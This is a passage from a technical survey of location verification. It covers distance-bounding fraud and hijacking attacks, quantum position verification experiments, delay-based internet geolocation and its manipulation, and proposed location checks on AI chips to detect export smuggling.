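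In 2011, Dürholz and colleagues proposed a definition of terrorist fraud called SimTF. Under this definition, a fraud does not count as successful if someone could use everything the accomplice saw during it to pass alone at least as often as the accomplice did with help, because the prover has then given away the means to pass without further help. Almost no existing protocol met this standard, and Fischlin and Onete later suggested that it was too strict. The survey also calls it less realistic, because it forbids the prover and the accomplice to communicate during the timed rounds.

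Fischlin and Onete then offered a weaker definition, GameTF, under which whatever the accomplice keeps from the prover's help only has to give a later attacker a better chance than ordinary mafia fraud would. They claimed that their modified Swiss-Knife protocol satisfied it. The protocol uses two secret keys, one to generate the first register and the other to link the two registers. Vaudenay found that the accomplice always passes if the prover reveals the linking key and one register and handles the untimed messages itself. In later sessions, the linking key gives the accomplice a chance of about 1/2 per round, which is no better in practice than an outsider's. Vaudenay concluded that either the proof was wrong or the definition failed to capture the fraud, since it counts even a negligible advantage as real harm to the prover.

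Boureanu, Mitrokotsa and Vaudenay preferred a definition that lets the accomplice collect information left over from several frauds. It also sets separate thresholds for the accomplice's success with help and later success without it. Vaudenay's own proposal, soundness, goes further and requires that a program can reconstruct the key from the information available to the devices near the verifier during several successful runs.

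The choice of definition affects the protection against other attacks. To satisfy a stricter form of SimTF, Fischlin and Onete's FO protocol includes a second way to pass, which honest provers never use. It is meant for anyone who knows most of the linking key, but an outsider can also try it with a random guess. Vaudenay calculated that if the verifier requires 90% of 144 replies to be correct, this raises an outsider's chance of passing from about $2^{-80}$ to $2^{-18}$, or 1 in 260,000, and the protocol needs 724 rounds to bring it back down. For a door lock, mafia fraud is probably the greater danger, so weakening the protection against it to satisfy the stricter definition looks like a poor trade.

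The 2017 survey found little consensus on which definitions were appropriate and noted that researchers had also changed their own. A claim that a protocol "resists terrorist fraud" therefore means little without a definition and an error tolerance.

### Hijacking an honest neighbour

*Distance Hijacking Attacks on Distance Bounding Protocols* (Cremers, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2012) describes a case that the traditional list left out, in which a dishonest, distant prover exploits an honest one near the verifier. In the paper's example, a thief with a stolen smart card sits in a van outside a secure building. Nobody inside will help the thief, so terrorist fraud is impossible, but the thief may be able to exploit an employee inside who is logging in with their own card.

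Brands and Chaum's protocol fails here because the timed rounds don't identify who is replying. The employee's card answers the challenges, and only the closing signature identifies the signer. If the thief can replace that signature with one made by the stolen card, the verifier attributes the employee's distance to the thief.

Cremers and colleagues analysed 19 protocols and found hijacking attacks on ten, including two attacks that other researchers had already reported. Protocols that closely follow Brands and Chaum's were generally vulnerable. One was the signal-reflecting design by Rasmussen and Čapkun, who both worked on the hijacking study. The protocols derived from Hancke and Kuhn's resisted hijacking, as did Swiss-Knife, because their timed replies depend on a key that the prover shares with the verifier.

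The study offers two repairs, neither of which adds a message. With *explicit linking*, the reply includes a value calculated from the prover's identity and a secret random number. With *implicit linking*, the prover puts its identity into the commitment it sends at the start, before anyone else knows the random number inside. The researchers proved with a computer-checked model that these repairs stop the attacks they had found. For implicit linking, the proof assumes that a verifier never mistakes its own signals for a reply. Over a network, a prover that signs each timed reply with its own key creates the same kind of link. Two obvious alternatives do not work. Mixing the prover's name into its replies with XOR fails if two names differ in only a few bits, since the cheat has to guess only those bits. Encrypting the untimed messages fails because the timed ones remain open to anyone.

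The repairs protect a protocol only when it runs alone. If an honest device nearby supports another protocol that lets the other party choose the device's reply bits, a cheat can make that device give the right answers, even against Hancke and Kuhn's protocol. The two protocols must use similar hardware for the fast replies, but they don't need to share keys. Cremers and colleagues suggest using incompatible hardware for different protocols, or placing decoy provers near the verifier. The decoys work with the key-leak defence, because a cheat who exploits a decoy has to give it most of the key.

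Hijacking becomes more powerful when several verifiers combine their distances to calculate a position. A cheat who uses a different honest device's distance for each verifier can appear to be at a point where there is no device. Chiang and colleagues' positioning scheme was vulnerable to this attack, despite a proof of "maximal security". The proof showed that someone had to be at the claimed place, but the scheme relied on Brands and Chaum's protocol to establish who it was.

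### Why colluding devices can imitate one

If the prover has no secret key, verifiers using ordinary messages cannot confirm its position from timing alone when cheating devices can work together from several places. Chandran, Goyal and colleagues proved this in *Position Based Cryptography* (2009).

For example, suppose verifiers A and B are 600 km apart on a straight line, and the prover claims to be halfway between them. Suppose also that signals travel at 300 km per millisecond and calculations take no time. Both verifiers send a challenge at time zero, and the correct answer depends on both challenges. The challenges reach the midpoint at 1 ms, and an honest prover's answer reaches both verifiers at 2 ms.

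Two cheating devices, one 150 km from A and the other 150 km from B, can answer on time even if the midpoint is empty. A's challenge reaches the first device at 0.5 ms. The device copies it and lets the original travel on. B's challenge arrives at 1.5 ms, so the device can calculate the answer and return it to A at 2 ms, when A expects it. The second device does the same for B.

The attack works because anyone can copy a classical message without changing it. Adding verifiers or making the calculations harder does not prevent it. Chandran and colleagues showed that the attack works even if the cheaters have only ordinary computers and the verifiers have unlimited computing power. Hiding some of the verifiers does not prevent it if the cheaters learn whether each attempt succeeded.

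The verifiers still learn that the colluding devices must lie within a region shaped roughly like a stretched sphere around the line between the verifiers, as *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* (Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains. But however precise the clocks are, this region includes the verifiers' own positions and is wider than the distance between them.

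One solution is to give every prover tamper-proof hardware containing a secret that nobody can copy. The two cheating devices above can then no longer both calculate the answer, because only one of them has the secret. This is why location checks on chips rely so heavily on the device key.

Chandran and colleagues proposed another defence, in which the verifiers broadcast so much random data that the attackers can store only part of it as it passes. Brody, Dziembowski and colleagues say in *Position-Based Cryptography and Multiparty Communication Complexity* (2017) that the scheme's security proof needs another strong restriction on the attackers besides limited memory.

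### What quantum signals add

Quantum position verification replaces part of the challenge with qubits, which nobody can copy. A qubit, such as the polarisation of a single photon, gives a reliable result only when measured in the right basis, or detector setting. Measuring it in the wrong basis can give a wrong result and destroys the original state.

In the example above, A could also send a qubit, with the two challenges together determining the measurement basis. An honest prover at the midpoint learns the basis at 1 ms, measures the qubit once and sends the result to both A and B, where it arrives at 2 ms. The dishonest device near A can receive the qubit but does not learn the basis until B's challenge arrives at 1.5 ms. It can still answer A on time, but its result takes another 1.5 ms to reach B and arrives at 3 ms. If it sent the qubit to the other device instead, it would not have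 an answer for A in time.

This approach has its own impossibility result. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, 2010) proved that no such protocol is secure if the attackers can share unlimited entanglement. Entangled particles give correlated measurement results however far apart they are. Two devices that share them in advance can use quantum teleportation, which transfers a qubit's state with the aid of an ordinary message. The general attack may need an enormous amount of entanglement, so designers try to make cheating impractical. *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States* (Fan-Yuan, Shan and colleagues, 2026) builds on protocols in which the honest prover handles one qubit per round, while the number of entangled pairs a successful attack needs grows with the length of the classical challenge.

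Behera and Goyal (2026), in *Breaking the Bounded Entanglement Barrier for Quantum Position Verification*, found a way to make collusion even harder. The prover stores a qubit until one of the verifiers asks for it back at a random moment. An honest prover just waits, but colluders must be ready to teleport the qubit at every moment when the request might come, and each attempt uses entanglement. If time were continuous, no finite supply would be enough. Real clocks have a limited number of ticks, so the impossibility result applies again, but the quantum memory that colluders need grows with the number of ticks. The result is still far from practical, because with the constants in the proof, limiting such colluders to one success in 1,000 attempts would take about 70 million rounds.

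In February 2025, Kanneworff and others described a single-photon experiment in *Towards experimental demonstration of quantum position verification using true single photons*. In *Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification for Metropolitan Area Networks* (2026), Kon, Bigagli and colleagues call the experiment a partial implementation that is not secure against entangled adversaries. Three fuller demonstrations appeared in 2026.

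Kavuri and colleagues placed two verifiers 195 m apart and ran their protocol 335 times, for two or four minutes each. The verifiers do not need to trust the quantum equipment, because the statistics of its results show whether it worked correctly. Along the line between the verifiers, the protocol confined the prover to a region 2.47 times smaller than the best classical protocol could. Cheats have at most a $2^{-64}$ chance of success, but this is guaranteed only if they share almost no entanglement beforehand. The limit is an average of 0.000008 per trial, on a scale where one perfectly entangled pair of qubits counts as 1.

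Fan-Yuan and colleagues used faint laser pulses instead of single photons and put their verifiers 2 km apart. They located the prover to within 75 m. The classical challenges totalled 40 bits per round, which raises the amount of entanglement an attacker needs. A verification takes 10 million rounds, or about five seconds at their rate of 2 million a second. They sent the classical messages through hollow-core fibre to keep the signals close to the speed of light in a vacuum. This fibre is more expensive and much less common than ordinary fibre.

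Lost photons are a serious problem at longer distances, because a cheat who guesses the wrong basis can claim that the photon never arrived. Kon and colleagues avoid much of this problem by having the prover create entangled pairs and send one photon of each pair to a verifier. If that photon gets lost, the verifier can safely ignore the round, because nobody at the prover's position knew the basis at the time. Only losses in the prover's equipment still matter. With 16 possible bases, a cheat guesses correctly 6.25% of the time, so an honest prover must detect more than that share of its photons.

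In an experiment dated September 2026, Kon and colleagues verified a prover about 60 m away with commercially available parts and 22 minutes of data. The prover detected 19.96% of its photons, just above the required 19.86%, and the error rate was 1.23%, just below the limit of 1.31%. The mathematical proof covers powerful adversaries who share entanglement, but for the demonstration the team assumed that cheats use the same strategy independently in every round and have limited access to the function that chooses the basis. Even under these assumptions, cheats could pass up to 1% of the time. Kon and colleagues expect better hardware to cut the measurement time to under a second.

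All three experiments covered short distances, and the verifiers need quantum equipment. *Classical Verifier Position Verification from Non-Local Games* (Kon, Kaleoglu and Chakraborty, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the verifiers send and receive only ordinary messages, while several devices at the prover's site share entanglement. No photons have to travel between verifier and prover, so distance no longer causes photon loss. The devices could all be in one data centre, and passing the test would show that they were there. Nobody has built the system yet, and it would locate the quantum devices, not the AI chips beside them.

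## Estimating location from internet delays

One timed reply places a device inside a circle around the landmark server that sent the challenge, but doesn't show in which direction the device lies. With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each, and the device must be where all the circles overlap. *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (Weinberg, Cho and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a computer that is within 500 km of Bourges in France, 500 km of Cromer in England and 800 km of Randers in Denmark, and so must be roughly in Belgium.

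Satellite navigation also calculates a position from several distances, but its distances are almost exact. Internet messages take detours and wait in queues, so the circles drawn from their delays are too large. The circles overlap in a region rather than at a point, and the size of that region depends on how well the verifier can convert delay into distance.

### Constraint-based geolocation

Early methods looked for the landmark whose delays most resembled the device's, and gave that landmark's position as the answer. Gueye, Ziviani and colleagues (2004), in *Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts*, used overlapping circles instead. The single-link formula would give a safe radius for each circle, but real connections are so much slower than a straight fibre that the circles would be huge. Their algorithm therefore calibrates each landmark first:

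1. Landmark $i$ measures its round-trip time to every other landmark. The distances between landmarks are known.
2. Software plots these times against distance and finds the line $y = m_i x + b_i$ that runs as close as possible to the points without passing above any of them. The slope $m_i$ is the extra time per kilometre, which can't be less than light in fibre needs. The intercept $b_i$ is a fixed delay, such as a slow local connection.
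3. The landmark measures its round-trip time $d_i$ to the device. The radius of its circle is
$$\hat g_i = \frac{d_i - b_i}{m_i}.$$
4. The software finds the region where all the circles overlap. It takes the centre of the region as its best guess and the area as a measure of uncertainty.

Suppose a landmark's line has a fixed delay of 4 ms and a slope of 0.02 ms per kilometre. A round trip of 24 ms then gives a radius of 1,000 km, whereas the fibre formula would give 2,400 km.

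The smaller radius can be too small, because the line represents the best connections seen during calibration. A device with an even better connection can lie outside the circle. If this happens with every landmark, the circles may not overlap at all, and the algorithm gives no answer. If it happens with only some landmarks, the circles may overlap in the wrong place.

Gueye and colleagues tested the algorithm on recorded delays among 42 computers in Western Europe and among 95 in the continental United States. They treated each computer in turn as the device to be found and used the others as landmarks.

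| Result | Western Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Median error | 22 km | 95 km |
| Mean error | 78 km | 182 km |
| 80% of errors are below | 134 km | 277 km |
| Regions smaller than 1,000 km² | 65% | 25% |

Accuracy improved little beyond about 30 landmarks. Every region contained the computer being located, but the calibration apparently included that computer's own delays, which would guarantee this result. The computers were on well-connected networks and no one tried to cheat, so the errors are probably close to the smallest this algorithm can achieve. A Stanford class replicated the study in 2018, according to the bibliography entry for the paper by Gueye and colleagues.

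### Why delay is a poor ruler

Internet traffic often takes an indirect route. IAPS describes a packet from Moscow to New York that might travel through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of about 7,500 km. In a more extreme case, the round trip from Seoul to Shanghai mentioned earlier took about as long as the one to Bratislava, although Shanghai is only about 870 km away and a round trip over straight fibre would take less than 10 ms. A single conversion from delay to distance therefore couldn't be right for both cities.

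Taking many measurements and keeping the shortest, or one near it, removes most of the delay from queues but none of the delay from indirect routes.

Routing through another city can also make a location estimate less precise. In the European data, messages between Porto and the other landmarks seemed to pass through Lisbon, which added about 5 ms. The algorithm could therefore place Porto only within a 57,000 km² circle around Lisbon, about two thirds the area of Portugal. More landmarks in Germany or France would not have helped, because their messages would have taken the same route.

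The position of the landmarks matters as much as their number. Weinberg and colleagues write that the hardest case is a device far from all the landmarks, with all of them in the same direction. They used computers from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide internet measurement network whose permanent stations were mostly in Europe, with only a few in Africa. When they compared several algorithms on computers around the world, simple models of delay and distance worked better overall than elaborate ones. Their data suggested that congestion was the reason.

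### Choosing a speed

The verifier also has to decide how fast a signal could have travelled. The table shows what a 20 ms round trip implies under three assumptions. The last uses Weinberg and colleagues' calibration of one landmark and ignores any fixed delay.

| Assumed top speed | Distance limit | When the limit is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Light in a vacuum, 300 km per ms | 3,000 km | Never, if the clock and the landmark's position are right |
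| Light in fibre, 200 km per ms | 2,000 km | A radio or laser link carries the signal part of the way |
| Calibrated landmark, 93.5 km per ms | 935 km | The device has a better connection than those used for calibration |

The vacuum limit is the safest, but it makes honest devices look much further away than they are. Researchers sometimes put the typical speed of internet traffic at 4/9 of the speed of light, or about 133 km per millisecond. At that speed, the round trip to an honest device 600 km away takes 9 ms. For that delay, the vacuum limit is 1,350 km and the fibre limit is 900 km. If a forbidden country begins 1,000 km from the landmark, the verifier can clear this device with the fibre limit but not with the vacuum limit. This is why IAPS expects the vacuum limit to leave so many honest devices unconfirmed.

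A calibrated limit can also be too short for some honest devices by design. In an undated design note, IAPS recommends a 2024 method by Sheng and others that sets the calibration curve so that about 95% of known distances fall within the limit. If the errors at different landmarks were independent, at least one of ten circles would be too small about 40% of the time. Such a method therefore has to tolerate some disagreement between landmarks rather than require all the circles to overlap.

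### Finding a device and ruling out a country

A verifier may want to find a device, or may only want to rule out that it is in a forbidden area. The same circles can be used for both, but a prover that deliberately delays its replies can disrupt the first task much more than the second.

Extra delay makes the circles larger. The enlarged region still contains all of the original one, so a device that was inside it remains inside. But the centre of the region moves, so a verifier that treats the centre as the device's location can get the wrong answer. To rule out a forbidden area, the verifier needs the whole region to lie outside it, so extra delay can never help clear a device, though it may prevent the verifier from clearing one.

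In *Dude, where's that IP?* (2010), Gill, Ganjali and colleagues measured how far a prover can move the estimated centre in constraint-based geolocation. They took delays from 50 computers in North America and simulated 2,500 attempts to make one of them appear somewhere else. The simulated prover knew where the landmarks were and could delay replies, but could not speed them up or tamper with the landmarks.

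For false locations within North America, the algorithm's estimate was a median of 1,143 km from the place the cheat was aiming for, or 671 km if the cheat also knew the landmarks' calibration lines. Even this imprecise control can be enough to put a computer in the wrong country. Computers in Canada appeared to be in the United States in 65% of attempts without the calibration lines and 89% with them. For targets outside North America, the error was never less than 4,947 km. A device in Europe also can't appear to be among landmarks in North America, because all of its replies would have to arrive sooner.

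The attack also often made the regions many times larger, which could reveal it. Gill and colleagues considered discarding any result with a region over a million square kilometres. This rule would have caught 64% of attempts by a cheat without the calibration lines, and 83% of attempts by a cheat who had them, because that cheat added more delay. But it would have caught only 26% of attempts to move a device by less than 1,000 km. Short moves are hard to distinguish from ordinary network noise, and a smuggler near a border may need only a short move.

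None of these attacks removes the true location from the region. A verifier that looked at the whole region would have seen that the Canadian computers could still be in Canada.

This protection depends on how the verifier decides. If it accepts every claim that the measurements do not contradict, extra delay helps a dishonest owner. IAPS gives the example of a chip in Kaliningrad, Russia, whose owner claims it is in Gdańsk, Poland, about 100 km away. A little extra delay would enlarge the region of possible locations enough to cover both cities. The verifier would then have shown that the chip could be in Gdańsk, but would not have ruled out Russia.

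The protection also fails if the software treats a slow reply as evidence that a device is far away. Octant, a later algorithm, does this by drawing a ring around each landmark, which excludes nearby places as well as distant ones. Weinberg and colleagues cite research that found these minimum distances invalid when queues are long. Deliberately delaying a reply has the same effect as a queue.

Weinberg and colleagues used delays to test whether commercial proxy servers were in the countries their providers claimed. A proxy server passes on a customer's internet traffic so that it seems to come from another country. One company advertised servers in North Korea, Vatican City and all but seven of the world's other sovereign states. The team tested 2,269 servers from seven companies, which together claimed to cover 222 countries and territories.

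Most of the servers ignored direct timing requests, so the researchers sent messages through each one and subtracted the time between their own computer and the server. They used a few landmarks on every continent to identify the server's continent, then 25 more on that continent to narrow down its location. At least a third of the servers were definitely not in the advertised country, and another third might not have been. The researchers could disprove a claim without locating a server exactly, for example by showing that a server advertised as being in North Korea must be in Belgium, the Netherlands or Germany.

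This is good evidence that delays can expose false claims by real businesses. But the companies probably did not expect anyone to time their servers, so the study is little evidence of how well the method works against a prover who prepares for it.

### Client Presence Verification

*CPV* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2015) presents a test designed for provers who do prepare. The test, Client Presence Verification, is meant for websites that may serve customers only in certain places, such as gambling or streaming services. The customer's computer reports a location, and three landmarks that form a triangle around that location check whether the computer is inside the triangle, without estimating its position.

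The check tests whether the customer's computer is inside a triangle with landmarks at its corners. Lines from a point inside a triangle to its corners divide it into three smaller triangles, whose areas add up to the area of the whole. If the point is outside, the three areas add up to more. The landmarks measure the delays between one another and to the customer's computer, and the check uses those delays as side lengths to compare the areas. Because only relative lengths matter, congestion that slows all the connections together largely cancels out.

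The delays have to be one-way times, because the two directions of an internet connection often have different delays. Between two landmarks about 950 km apart, the median delay was 30 ms one way and 16 ms the other. In 55% of the 80 pairs that Abdou and colleagues examined, the faster direction took less than three quarters as long as the slower one. The faster direction is usually the better guide to distance, but measuring it directly would require a trustworthy clock at the customer's end.

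Instead, each landmark sends the customer's computer a signed timestamp, and the computer forwards it to the other landmarks. This gives the time from landmark A through the computer to landmark B, and the time from B through the computer to A. The software keeps the shorter of the two and does the same for the other pairs. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the one-way delays between the computer and the three landmarks, the result might be

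$$a+b=7,\qquad a+c=8,\qquad b+c=9,$$

which gives $a=3$, $b=4$ and $c=5$.

A cheat can increase one of these sums by holding back a timestamp. If $b+c$ rises from 9 to 13, the solution becomes $a=1$, $b=6$ and $c=7$, and the computer seems closer to one landmark than it is. But Abdou and colleagues proved that, for distances on a flat surface, a point outside the triangle cannot appear inside it unless at least one sum decreases, which would require the cheat to make a message travel faster. Impossible combinations, such as a triangle with one side longer than the other two together, count against the customer.

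The landmarks repeat the measurement and accept the claim if enough of the rounds pass. For each triangle, the operator sets the required share of passing rounds and a tolerance for the areas by testing computers at known locations.

Abdou and colleagues tested the system in April 2013 with 80 computers in the United States and Canada. They chose 34 triangles, ranging from about the size of Maryland to about the size of Spain. For each triangle, every computer other than the three landmarks claimed to be at the centre. The computer was inside the triangle in 146 of the 2,447 tests and outside it in the other 2,301.

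| Honest computers included | Rounds | Honest computers rejected | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 35% | 3.9% |
| All | 600 | 13% | 7.3% |
| Only those well inside the triangle | 10 | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Only those well inside the triangle | 600 | 2.0% | 1.0% |

"Well inside" means that the distance to the nearest side was at least 10% of that side's length. An operator with enough landmarks can often meet this condition by choosing a suitable triangle for each claim. False claims were also easier to detect when the computer was farther from the claimed location, and the system rejected 97% of those from computers more than 200 km away.

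These error rates are probably optimistic. The researchers chose the best settings for each triangle using the same computers they used to count errors, and a triangle had only about four honest computers on average, so error rates could be higher for new computers. The paper also reports no test in which computers outside a triangle held back messages. Its claim that added delay would not fool the method rests on the geometric proof, which assumes that delays behave like distances on a map, though they often do not.

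A later summary, *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (Abdou and van Oorschot, 2019), reports that adding simulated Wi-Fi delays to the honest computers' measurements raised the share of honest computers wrongly rejected to 4% and the share of false claims wrongly accepted to 2%. It also describes a relay attack, in which a proxy inside the triangle handles the timestamps for a customer outside it. The proposed defence requires whoever forwards a timestamp to solve a small puzzle first, so that a proxy serving many customers builds up a queue and falls behind. A proxy serving only one customer would have no such queue. Client Presence Verification does not use a device key, which would tie the replies to one machine.

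### Fast private links and compromised landmarks

A circle that is too small can wrongly rule out a forbidden area. A prover can't make a circle too small by waiting to reply, but this can happen if the prover's connection is faster than the verifier assumed or if a landmark reports a false time.

Estimating location from delays requires assuming that no private link between the places in question is much better than the public internet. Gondree and Peterson acknowledged this in a 2013 paper quoted by IAPS, and noted that a cloud provider might violate this assumption by leasing spare cable, known as dark fibre, for private use. According to IAPS, most of the literature takes the assumption for granted, and nobody had calculated how much such a link would change the estimated location.

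Light travels no faster in a private fibre than in a public one, so a limit based on the speed of light in fibre remains valid. A private link only removes detours and queues, which lets a more distant device answer in time. A calibrated limit may not hold, however. With the landmark in the earlier table, calibrated at 93.5 km per millisecond, a device on a perfectly straight fibre could be about 2.1 times as far away as the calculated limit. A verifier that suspects private links should therefore use the larger circles based on the speed of light in fibre instead of the calibrated ones, even though it will then clear fewer honest devices.

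A compromised landmark is harder to guard against, because it can report any time, regardless of physical limits. According to IAPS, Jiang and others found in 2021 that an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift the estimated location by about 700 km. If the verifier requires all the circles to overlap, one falsely short time can exclude the true location.

A landmark inside a suspect country would give the best measurements of devices there, but IAPS points out that the country's own agents could reach it most easily. Two later designs try to rely less on any single landmark. *VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) uses no trusted landmarks. Instead, the computers in a network measure delays between randomly chosen pairs, and the system is designed to work even if attackers control some of the computers, announce false locations and manipulate the measurements. According to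 the IAPS design note, it is accurate to about 100 km in Europe, using 80 computers from a network of 3,500 as landmarks. The method by Sheng and others achieved similar accuracy in the United States with 450 landmarks, and is meant to stay accurate when a fraction of them are compromised or faulty.

### Checking where cloud data is kept

Cloud customers have reasons to check where their data is even if they do not suspect the provider of moving it to save money. Gill and colleagues explain that privacy and audit laws may require a customer to keep its virtual machines in certain countries. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that the provider can move between data centres like a file, and a dishonest employee might move one somewhere easier to attack. Even a customer who trusts the provider may need independent evidence of location for an auditor.

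The timing messages have to reach the virtual machine itself, because a proxy at the promised site could otherwise answer for it. Gill and colleagues suggest putting a secret key inside a tamper-proof virtual machine. The provider could still leave a copy at the promised site to answer the checks, but Gill and colleagues consider this impractical, since the provider was trying to avoid running a machine there. That argument works for a provider that wants to save money, but not for someone who wants a second copy abroad, because the original stays at the promised site and passes every check. Jiang and others protected the keys with Intel SGX, a sealed-off area of a processor, on both the landmark and the machine being located.

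A cloud provider, unlike an ordinary customer, also controls part of the network and can make that part look different from what it is. This can mislead algorithms that improve their accuracy by locating the routers along the way as well as the final machine. Octant, one such algorithm, had a median error of only 35 to 40 km with honest targets. Gill and colleagues argue that a provider with at least three widely separated connections to the internet could in theory make a machine appear to be anywhere. They conclude that these more accurate methods are less secure than those that use delay alone.

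In *Server Location Verification (SLV) and Server Location Pinning*, Abdou and van Oorschot (2017) adapted their method for verifying customers' locations to servers. They suggest that a cloud provider could use the results as evidence that its servers are in a country with favourable privacy laws. Their tests used pairs of landmarks 700 to 1,000 km apart, which can confirm that a server is within a circle 350 to 500 km in radius. The larger circle is about the size of an average country, so confirming that a server is in a country as small as Belgium, as a contract might require, would take landmarks much closer together.

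## Location checks for AI chips

An export regulator mainly needs to know that a chip is not in a restricted country. IAPS therefore treats smuggling as a separate, simpler problem than locating a chip anywhere in the world, and thinks a check for it is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. The proposed system has five steps:

1. A registry lists each controlled chip's serial number, its buyer and its declared location.
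2. The installed chip answers a challenge from a landmark server and signs the answer with its device key.
3. The landmark measures the round-trip time and converts it into a maximum distance.
4. If no restricted country lies within that distance, the chip passes. Otherwise its location stays unconfirmed.
5. The regulator investigates unconfirmed chips, for example by questioning the owner or sending an inspector.

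### The registry and the reply

IAPS takes the idea of a registry from two 2023 papers, one by Shavit and one by Baker. Mobile networks already use something similar. When a phone tries to connect, the network checks its identification number against a list of stolen handsets and can refuse to register the phone.

US officials have no comparable list of AI chips. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) holds export licences and filings, which show how many chips a customer has received over time but not how many it still has. General record-keeping rules don't require owners to log their inventories. Only certain approved data centres must, and they report twice a year. A registry would also have to follow each chip through several sales. Feldgoise told Tavenner that a chip may pass from its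 designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user.

The registry makes cheating harder because a smuggled chip has to appear to be at its declared site, not just somewhere permitted. IAPS expects that smugglers would need chips registered within a few hundred kilometres of their real location, and such chips would be harder to buy in bulk.

The chip needs a unique secret key, secure storage for it, and software that communicates with the landmarks. IAPS says that Nvidia's and AMD's existing AI chips contain security modules that could probably meet these requirements after a firmware update (a change to the chip's built-in software). Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the key.

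A smuggled chip may never respond, because its owner can block the connection. The regulator then can't tell where the chip is, but can still look up the buyer in the registry. IAPS would treat a missing response as suspicious, especially from a chip that used to report. It would also look for a sudden change in a chip's usual delay, which could mean someone has moved it. Changing a data centre's internet connection would also change the delay, so this evidence could only justify further investigation.

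### Which places a landmark can clear

IAPS gives a rule for planning where to put landmarks. A location $L$ is "in coverage" if its distance to the nearest restricted place $R$ is greater than the distance limit $D$:

$$\min_R \lVert L - R \rVert > D.$$

IAPS describes $L$ only as "a given geographic location". The rule is correct if $L$ is the landmark's position, but it can fail if $L$ is the chip's position. Suppose a restricted country begins 600 km east of the landmark, an honest chip is 500 km west of it, and the measured delay puts the chip within 700 km of the landmark. The chip is 1,100 km from the border, so the inequality holds. But the 700 km circle around the landmark extends 100 km into the restricted country, so the verifier can't rule that country out.

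For signals in fibre, each 100 km between the landmark and the nearest restricted place allows 1 ms of round-trip time. Singapore is roughly 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a reply reaching a landmark in Singapore in less than about 20 ms would show that the chip is not in Hainan. A chip in Singapore should easily reply that fast. Seoul is only about 600 km from the Chinese port of Qingdao, so a landmark in Seoul would need a reply in under 6 ms to rule Qingdao out. The North Korean border is about 50 km from Seoul, which allows only 0.5 ms, so the regulator would need some other reason to rule out North Korea.

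IAPS thinks several landmarks would probably be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are far from restricted countries such as China and Russia. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of South-East Asia, one landmark might cover only a large city or a small region. IAPS initially estimates that the whole world would need several dozen landmarks at most.

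### A chip in Tokyo and a chip in Shanghai

IAPS illustrates the check with measured delays between data centres. In its example, a Japanese company buys a controlled chip and says it is in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. Either the chip is in Tokyo, or the company has sold it to a restricted Chinese firm, which has installed it in Shanghai. The table doubles IAPS's one-way times to give round trips, and adds the real distances and the limits set by the speed of light in a vacuum.

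| | Chip in Tokyo | Chip in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip time to Osaka | 9.33 ms | 48.48 ms |
| Distance limit, light in fibre | 933 km | 4,848 km |
| Distance limit, light in a vacuum | 1,400 km | 7,272 km |
| Real distance from Osaka | about 400 km | about 1,360 km |
| IAPS's conclusion | China is implausible | China cannot be ruled out |

The Tokyo chip passes by only about a quarter of a millisecond, even though the two delays differ by a factor of five. The part of China nearest Osaka is the corner of Jilin province beside Russia and North Korea, about 960 km away, so any reply slower than about 9.6 ms would leave some of China inside the circle.

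IAPS took its delays from ordinary network tests between data centres, which don't include the time a real chip would need to sign its answer. If signing took half a millisecond and the verifier didn't allow for it, the chip in this example would fail the check despite being in its reported location. A landmark server in Tokyo would solve the problem, and IAPS left one out only for the exercise.

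If a regulator cared about Shanghai but not about a remote corner of Jilin, it could raise the threshold to about 13.6 ms, the shortest possible round trip between Osaka and Shanghai by fibre. Chips that really are in Tokyo would pass comfortably, while a chip in Shanghai would need a nearly straight private cable to pass. However, the check would no longer rule out every location in China.

The result also assumes that the signal travelled by fibre. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the distance limit for the Tokyo chip is 1,400 km, which just includes Shanghai. IAPS thinks it at least plausible that sophisticated and determined adversaries could use radio or laser to send signals faster than fibre does. This would take a lot of effort and might not work, because switching between cable and another medium at each end takes time. IAPS says regulators could use the vacuum limit if this became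 a serious concern. The Osaka landmark could then no longer rule out Shanghai as the location of the Tokyo chip.

North Korea lies within even the 933 km circle. IAPS dismisses it as a possible location because the country is so poorly connected to the internet that a chip there could hardly reach Osaka in under 5 ms one way. This is a sensible judgement about North Korea's network, but the speed of light alone does not rule the country out.

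### The price of a landmark network

IAPS estimates that a system of this kind would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It estimates that each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 initially, plus $2,000 to $6,500 a year for data-centre fees and maintenance, and calls these figures extremely tentative.

Fifty landmarks would cost $75,000 to $150,000 up front and $100,000 to $325,000 a year afterwards. A million dollars would last about nine years at the low end and about two and a half at the high end. The estimate is therefore plausible for the servers, but at the high end it leaves little for other expenses.

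The itemised costs exclude writing and testing the firmware, giving each chip a key, building the registry and paying people to investigate suspicious results. They are also based on a sparse network of landmarks. IAPS suggests placing several landmarks around each city of interest to make manipulated delays easier to detect, which it says would raise the cost significantly.

Even so, the landmarks would be cheap by government standards. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027. Even if the landmark network cost ten times IAPS's estimate, all in one year, it would use about 2% of that. Staff to follow up the results are probably scarcer than money. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained, and every chip that is where its owner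 says it is but has a slow connection would add to the bureau's work.

### Nvidia's monitoring software

Nvidia has its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor how their chips perform across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country the chips are in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

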